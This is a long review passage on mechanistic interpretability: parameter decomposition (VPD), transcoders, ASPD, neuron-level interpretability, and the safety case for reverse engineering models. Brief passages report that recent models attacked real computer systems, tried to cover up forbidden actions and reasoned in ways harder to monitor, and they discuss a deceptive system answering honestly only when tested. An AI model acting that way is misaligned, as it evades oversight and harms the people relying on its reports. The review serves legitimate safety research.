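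Bushnaq and colleagues reply that a decomposition only has to withstand the removals people would make in practice, though they think much more robustness is achievable. This is a reasonable standard for editing a model. But they also say it is unclear whether the present decomposition is robust enough for explanations to combine, and combining explanations was the main reason for requiring robustness.

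### Comparison with transcoders

The team also trained transcoders on the same model, some for single layers and some whose features write to several layers. They replaced all four MLP layers together and measured how much the loss rose. For a given number of active parts, VPD raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder, under all three ways of counting parts. However, the team had trained VPD on the model's final output and the transcoders in the usual way, on each layer's activations.

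VPD's lead disappeared when all the methods were trained on the final output. The best transcoders with 16 active features per layer raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. These transcoders had been trained on clean inputs, meaning the activations of the original model. When each one instead received activations already altered by the earlier transcoders, the loss rose by about 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained on altered inputs did badly on clean ones. VPD raised the loss by between 0.32 and 0.42 in every setting.

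This is probably because some transcoders learn to correct one another's errors instead of copying what each layer does. VPD has some advantage here because its training already includes many kinds of partial removal. Even so, anyone studying one layer at a time has good reason to prefer a method whose results don't depend on what happened to the other layers.

To compare interpretability, the team showed a language model several passages that activate a given part and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. VPD scored about as well as ordinary transcoders, but only after the team ignored importances below 0.1. They argue this is fair because it raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

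VPD's clearest advantage is on feature splitting. When the team varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed at about 6,500 to 7,000. (This count is lower than 10,000 because it includes only subcomponents that activate at least once per million tokens.) The number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size. 57% of features in the smaller single-layer transcoder had more than one close match in the larger version, compared with 2.7% of subcomponents between the smallest and largest VPD runs.

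VPD finds a stable number of parts, but the parts themselves differ somewhat between runs. The team repeated the decomposition from different random starting points and compared the results using the similarity score from Sharkey's 2022 report. The directions that subcomponents read from scored 0.52 and those they write to scored 0.48, while ordinary transcoders scored 0.81 for single layers and 0.61 across layers. Transcoders trained on the final output scored slightly lower than VPD. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a range of decompositions may be equally good. If so, the low scores are less worrying, but it is harder to describe any one decomposition as the network's true mechanisms.

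### Attention across several heads

VPD can also decompose attention, which has been difficult for sparse autoencoders. An attention head decides where to look by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position. VPD splits the query and key matrices into subcomponents, so the attention score becomes a sum over pairs:

score = Σ (V_q · x)(U_q · R U_k)(V_k · y)

Here x and y are the activations at the current and earlier positions. Each V is the direction a subcomponent reads from, each U is the part of its output that belongs to the given head, and R accounts for the distance between the two positions. A single pair of subcomponents can affect several heads.

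In the model's second layer, one head puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and researchers would normally call it the "previous token head". But other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this attention to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, which interact most strongly at short distances and are both needed at almost every position. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had been attending to them. Removing any of the other query subcomponents they tested had no distinguishable effect. The query subcomponent also pairs with a key subcomponent that responds to punctuation and line breaks, and this pair directs attention further back, to the edges of phrases and clauses.

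This is some of the best evidence for the method. The pair predicts what will happen in several heads at once, and the removal experiment confirms the prediction. The heads seem to read mostly different information from the recent tokens, which may be why the model uses several heads for the job, though the evidence for this is weak.

### Tracing a prediction

The team traced computations through the whole model with attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly each subcomponent influences later ones. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. One path in the graph uses attention in the last layer to carry the information that a princess is female to the word "lost". Another path detects the verb and makes a pronoun more likely.

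Six subcomponents along these two paths are enough to predict "her" with a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model. But under adversarial masks, the probability falls below 0.0005. A graph pruned to withstand such masks has 150 subcomponents, and the probability still falls to 0.443 under them. Bushnaq and colleagues think many published circuits may have the same weakness, because researchers usually test a small circuit by switching off everything else at once.

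The larger graph is still not a full explanation. For a single input, it gives the strength of each influence but not the function that turns one value into the next, so nobody could calculate the model's output from the graph alone. The estimates also rely on gradients, which can understate an influence when an attention head is close to its maximum.

### Editing emoticons by hand

If a subcomponent does one job, changing it should change that job and little else. The team found six subcomponents in the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not to the same character elsewhere. In one of these subcomponents, they replaced the direction it writes to with the direction for the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

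They compared this edit with LoRA, a standard way to fine-tune a model by training a small addition to its weights. A LoRA adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed nearby text less than the hand edit did, but it disturbed text in general more. An adapter trained on 947 examples did better than the hand edit on both measures. The team say they cherry-picked the task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to emoticons. But they also used the subcomponent to find the adapters' training examples, so the adapters benefited from the decomposition too. Such an edit could be useful when good training examples are hard to find.

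### Decomposing only what matters

A 67-million-parameter model is tiny by current standards, and decomposing a leading model would require scaling up by several orders of magnitude. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduce the computation needed by decomposing only the parts of a model that handle a chosen set of inputs. One catch-all component per matrix holds everything else. It stays fully on for ordinary text, but the adversary can remove it on the chosen inputs, so the subcomponents alone have to reproduce the model's behavior on those inputs.

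After tests on toy models and two short prompts, they applied this to CSS, the code that styles web pages, in the same four-layer model. It took about 7% of the computing power of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents. A model made of these alone stayed fairly close to the original on CSS (a divergence of about 0.6) but not on any other language they tested (2 or more).

Vigouroux and Sharkey then moved to a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings, about three times as many as before. Programmers usually load two popular Python libraries by typing "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". Vigouroux and Sharkey found subcomponents specific to each phrase and could erase either completion with almost no effect on other text. They also made the model complete "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np" by swapping the directions that two pairs of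 subcomponents write to. This is stronger evidence than the emoticon edit because training doesn't optimize for swaps and they tried no other pairs.

When they decomposed the model using only the two phrases and no ordinary text, removing any of the resulting subcomponents badly disrupted the model's performance on other text. This is a reason to be cautious about the GPT-2 experiment in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, which used just two sentences about athletes.

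The targeted method has its own weaknesses. On the four-layer model, it found 77 subcomponents for the two phrases, while the full decomposition uses 1,708 on the same text. This is partly because mechanisms that always appear together in the chosen inputs can merge. Backup mechanisms may also end up in the catch-all component, and there are early signs that this happened with CSS. Anyone trying to delete dangerous knowledge from a model would need to find those backups too. General knowledge is also much harder to remove than short memorized phrases.

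### A rival method

In September 2026, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai proposed a competing approach, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They object that a weight matrix has many possible decompositions and that the weights alone don't show which one the model uses, so ASPD uses activations to narrow the choice. It jointly learns a dictionary of activation features and a set of rank-one weight components, one for each feature. A component is on only when its feature is active. ASPD trains the features to reconstruct the activations and the components to reproduce the weight matrix's output, so it doesn't have to backpropagate from the model's final output.

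Cao and colleagues compared ASPD with VPD on one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B, with about 8 billion parameters. In the odd-one-out test on Qwen, ASPD scored 0.57 and VPD scored 0.22, compared with 0.2 for guessing. They also deleted components to change chosen features. ASPD's edits were 6.7 times as well targeted as random deletions, while VPD's were slightly worse than random.

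These results seriously challenge VPD, but they don't show that ASPD can decompose an 8-billion-parameter model. The largest model that Cao and colleagues fully decomposed was GPT-2 small, where ASPD recovered much of a known circuit for choosing between two names. They also trained the VPD versions themselves, and VPD usually needs extensive tuning for each new model. The editing test measured success with features from a separate sparse autoencoder, which may favour a method built around such features.

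The differences between VPD runs suggest that the objection about uniqueness is partly right. But VPD doesn't rely on the weights alone. It also tests how removing parts changes the output. ASPD drops both that test and the requirement that the components add up to the original weights, because the two had mixed effects on VPD's scores and generally lowered a transcoder's. Cao and colleagues show that an ordinary transcoder is a special case of their framework. ASPD therefore brings back the worry that led Sharkey away from autoencoders, which is that a part can be easy to interpret even if the network doesn't use it.

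### What kind of description

Sharkey and his colleagues want a short description of a model's computation, including the nonlinear steps where its parts interact. VPD instead looks for a short description of the parameters that the model needs on each input, which Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge is only a stand-in. A few simple matrices could still interact in a complicated way. Early checks suggest that interactions between VPD's subcomponents are simpler than they might have been, but the team has no general measure of how simple a part's computation is.

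Sharkey's interest in manifolds, which are smooth and often curved surfaces, raises a similar question. If a network computes with positions on such a surface, a list of separate directions or rank-one matrices may describe the surface accurately without showing its overall shape.

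## What Sharkey wants interpretability for, and who disagrees

Sharkey is looking for the right kind of description of neural networks in order to find out whether advanced AI systems are safe. On his page at MATS, he argues that understanding what a system is thinking is likely one of the few ways to get assurance about dangers such as deception when the stakes are high. He also thinks reverse engineering is one of the few ways people might get assurance that a system will generalise safely, meaning that it will behave well in situations its training did not cover. He thinks this matters most once systems become vastly more capable than humans. Apart from safety, he finds neural networks extremely interesting and much easier to study than brains.

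### What the argument needs

Sharkey words these claims carefully: he says "one of the few" ways, not the only one, and he doesn't say that reverse engineering would be enough by itself. The argument still depends on several premises, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

One premise is that watching a system's behaviour is not enough. A deceptive system could answer honestly whenever it suspects a test, and its answers would then look just like those of an honest system. The best support for this premise would be cases in which researchers examined a model's internals and found something it had hidden from ordinary tests.

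The tools must also find deception inside a model. Researchers could check this by training a model to deceive, so that they know the answer, and asking another team to find the deception. They would also have to try simpler tools for comparison. Google DeepMind made a similar comparison in its test on harmful requests, and a linear probe beat the sparse autoencoders, although that test concerned the user's intent and not the model's. Because a probe also reads the model's activations, the result supports looking inside models, but it casts doubt on whether anyone has to reverse-engineer them first.

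Assurance about new situations requires more, because nobody can test a system in every situation. Researchers would have to predict its behaviour from its mechanisms and check the predictions on inputs unlike the ones they had studied. They would also need a nearly complete account of those mechanisms, because any they missed might be dangerous. Vigouroux and Sharkey's swap of "np" and "pd" was a successful prediction of this kind on a very small scale. VPD is still far from giving a complete account, since some combinations of parts it marks as unneeded turn out to be essential.

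Finally, the method has to work on the largest systems before they become dangerous. Much of the disagreement with Sharkey is about this premise. The biggest model his team has fully decomposed has 67 million parameters.

### The joint review

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which Sharkey wrote with 28 co-authors, makes a broader case. He and Bilal Chughtai led the work, and Apollo Research compiled it on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder. It appeared in January 2025 and then in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that September. The review combines the views of researchers from companies, universities and non-profits, with a caveat that no individual author necessarily holds all of them. Sharkey's co-authors include Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, whose teams later moved away from full reverse engineering,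 and Tom McGrath of Goodfire, who later co-wrote a defence of reading neurons directly.

The review divides the field's problems into three groups. The first concerns methods, including the faults of sparse dictionary learning. The second concerns applying those methods to particular goals. The third covers social questions, such as how technical progress could help governments regulate AI.

Three of the applications directly concern safety: monitoring and auditing systems for unsafe reasoning, controlling their behaviour, and predicting what they will do. The review also discusses uses less related to safety, such as making models cheaper to run or extracting new scientific knowledge from them.

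Monitoring relates to Sharkey's concern about deception, and prediction to his concern about new situations. These uses need different depths of understanding. A monitor can be useful if it recognises one warning sign, even if nobody knows how the model produces it. To edit a model safely, researchers also need to know what else the edited part does. Predicting behaviour in unfamiliar situations demands the most understanding, and a full account of the mechanisms would help most there. The joint review offers the hope of greater assurance about AI systems, but the claim that there are few other ways to get it comes from Sharkey's own page rather than from the review he wrote with 28 co-authors.

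### Two waves and a possible third

In June 2025 Sharkey turned a talk he gave at Google DeepMind into an essay, *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, which he described as vague and handwavy. He used the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's theory of how sciences develop. In Kuhn's account, researchers in a new field agree on very little at first. They then settle on a paradigm, a shared set of concepts, methods and standards, and use it to solve problems. Problems that the paradigm can't solve accumulate until there is a crisis, and researchers gradually move to a new paradigm that handles them better.

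Sharkey argued that mechanistic interpretability already has a paradigm, although people often say it has not reached its first. He thought the field inherited it from computational neuroscience and connectionism, an older tradition of explaining the mind with networks of simple units. Researchers in those fields already held that networks represent things and that many neurons can share a representation. They also used similar methods. In 1959 the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel looked for the stimuli that most excite a neuron, much as interpretability researchers do now, and ablating part of a network resembles burning or cooling part of a brain. Sharkey thought this inheritance was unfortunate because computational neuroscience has not made a huge amount of progress.

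Within this paradigm he saw two smaller "waves". In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, many people doubted that neural networks had any interpretable structure, so finding some was a contribution. Polysemantic neurons then caused a crisis, although neuroscientists had long known of similar neurons under the name "mixed selectivity". The second wave began in 2022, when work on toy models of superposition prompted a search for a practical solution, which sparse dictionary learning provided.

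By 2025, Sharkey believed the second wave was in crisis too. Nobody had a satisfactory definition of a feature, and he had come to think many of the field's other confusions followed from this. He saw Google DeepMind's negative results as the final straw, though he granted that some researchers felt little need for a new approach and were still doing very good work.

He tentatively suggested that parameter decomposition could supply part of a third wave. It would treat mechanisms as basic and define a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. The mechanisms that later act on features would explain why those features have particular positions relative to one another. No mechanism could be missing, because the components must add up to the original parameters. Sharkey stressed that all this was "in theory", because the methods were not yet scalable or robust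 enough to show it in practice.

His team has since delivered some of this. VPD largely avoids feature splitting, as he predicted. But in the essay he also promised single components that span several layers or attention heads, and mechanisms with more than one dimension. SPD, which followed soon after, left both to a later grouping step. The promise that nothing can be missing also has a limit, because a mechanism must be somewhere in the sum but can still go unnoticed among the parts that the method marks as unneeded.

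Adam Shai, commenting on the essay, doubted that the change was fundamental. He rewrote one of Sharkey's passages with "activation decomposition" in place of "parameter decomposition" and suggested the passage worked about as well. He also thought that people who call features fundamental usually mean representations that affect the computation, which is why they test features by intervening on them. Sharkey replied that he had not called parameter decomposition a new paradigm or even a new wave. He agreed that it keeps most second-wave ideas, since its purpose is to solve second-wave problems. But he thought it differed in important ways and would make terms like "feature" and "circuit" less confusing.

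Sharkey is right about what he wrote. Shai's question still matters, because the case for switching to parameters depends on whether parameter methods reveal things that activation methods miss. VPD's results on attention are some evidence that they do.

Another commenter, TsviBT, asked what people should call a field that has no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that really matter. Sharkey had already conceded some of this in the essay, where he accepted that someone who views interpretability as a branch of machine learning could fairly call it pre-paradigmatic. He also told Shai that he wasn't sure the question mattered much for what researchers should do. The more practical disagreement is over whether researchers should respond to the crisis by finding better ways to reverse-engineer models or by pursuing different goals.

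### The turn to nearer-term work

Google DeepMind's team chose different goals. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that over the past year they had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to what they call pragmatic interpretability. They now work on problems that directly affect whether artificial general intelligence goes well and that suit their particular skills. They also measure their progress empirically, partly because sparse autoencoders disappointed them.

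Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact, which is close to Sharkey's aim. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also studies how models think at other levels of abstraction.

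Lindsey's reasons come mostly from the behaviour of recent models. Anthropic needs to understand misaligned behaviour, catch it during training and use, and anticipate how training will affect future models. Reading a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. People investigating these incidents often need to know what the model was thinking, or what in its situation led it to act that way.

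These reasons strengthen Sharkey's premise that outward behaviour is not enough. Lindsey wants better monitors that read a model's activations directly, so he and Sharkey agree on the need to look inside the model, but they differ on how much of it anyone has to understand first. Researchers can build a monitor for one kind of misbehaviour long before they fully understand the model. But they can only test it on misbehaviour they already know how to recognise, so they cannot test it on the unfamiliar situations that Sharkey worries about.

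The nearer-term teams have the stronger case for models already in use, because incidents are already happening and the full account isn't available yet. Sharkey's case is stronger for later systems, provided there is time to develop the methods. The two kinds of work can support each other, and Anthropic's team still does basic research on how models generalise.

### The case for reading neurons directly

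Two projects by Sharkey's colleagues at Goodfire challenge him from the opposite direction to Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which moved away from full reverse engineering. Nick Cammarata, who helped pioneer the study of individual neurons at OpenAI, thinks full reverse engineering may be much easier than people feared. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argued that researchers had misdiagnosed polysemanticity as superposition, and that most neurons make sense without any decomposition. He calls this a working hypothesis.

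Cammarata's most detailed evidence comes from InceptionV1, an early image classifier. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of neurons, for later neurons to read back. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination.

He also retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% of those in the new version's last layer were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. If superposition were the explanation, the smaller networks should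 have had neurons that each responded to unrelated things. This is good evidence against superposition as the main reason InceptionV1's neurons were hard to interpret, but it doesn't show that the same is true of language models.

Cammarata did a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, treating each neuron's positive and negative sides, or poles, separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

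Cammarata argues that many apparent exceptions come from neurons that start detecting related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another researcher could reasonably say this neuron detects two different things, so the percentages are uncertain. Cammarata warns that they depend on what counts as one thing and on how much weight one gives to weak activations.

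In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, of the MLP neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these blocks on each run, the model's loss rose by 2.9%. They describe this effect as modest, but a small percentage rise in loss can still be significant. In the VPD experiments, a rise of less than 5% was equivalent to losing almost three-quarters of the original training compute, though that model was far smaller.

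The team then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. They grouped each neuron's activations into modes, according to the job it was doing. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. This approach partly addresses Sharkey's complaint about sparse autoencoders, because it classifies a neuron by its role in the computation as well as by the text that activates it.

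AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron they studied, and another model used the description to predict when the neuron would fire. The predictions were 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that activate the neuron from random text. That test is fairly easy, since even a vague description could rule out most random text. In a harder test, the team switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing the strong activations could have repaired. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic, and that their descriptions work best when a neuron fires strongly.

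### What the critics answered

Many researchers welcomed Cammarata's essay, but others thought it claimed too much. MIT Technology Review reported several objections, summarised in the news digest *Media Monitor* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University called the argument little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic impression.

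Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so both could be roughly right. Someone can know what every worker in a factory does and still not know how the factory makes its product. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. These reactions came before the November study, which gives the argument stronger support but covers only the MLP neurons of one model in detail.

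The pseudonymous critic testingthewaters (2026) praised the work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* but asked which texts it relied on. A good explanation should predict what a model does in new situations and tell people more than they could learn by reading the prompt. The critic proposed trying the method on nonsense, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Sharkey has a similar concern about generalisation. A neuron that seems to do one thing in ordinary text could do another in the rare situations that matter most for safety.

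### What it means for Sharkey's two methods

Sharkey is not an author of either Goodfire work. The two works could weaken the case for sparse autoencoders more than the case for parameter decomposition, because if MLP neurons are mostly readable already, there is much less reason to train a second network to replace them. Cammarata's argument is also consistent with Sharkey's later complaint that an autoencoder can lead researchers to study something other than the network itself.

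However, most of the 2023 work by Cunningham and colleagues examined the residual stream, which isn't made of neurons, so researchers still need some way to find meaningful directions there. The toy models show that superposition can happen, but how common it is in trained networks remains an open question.

Parameter decomposition is less exposed to this objection because it doesn't assume that neurons are the wrong units. Each neuron's weights within a matrix already form a rank-one piece, so if neurons are a network's mechanisms, a good decomposition should be able to find them. It would also cover the attention layers, which the November study of MLP neurons leaves out.

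Researchers could test this by running VPD on a model whose neurons seem easy to read. If the subcomponents were mixtures of many neurons and predicted the model's behaviour no better than the neurons did, VPD would add complexity without benefit. If they predicted it better with the same number of active parts, even networks with readable neurons would be worth decomposing.
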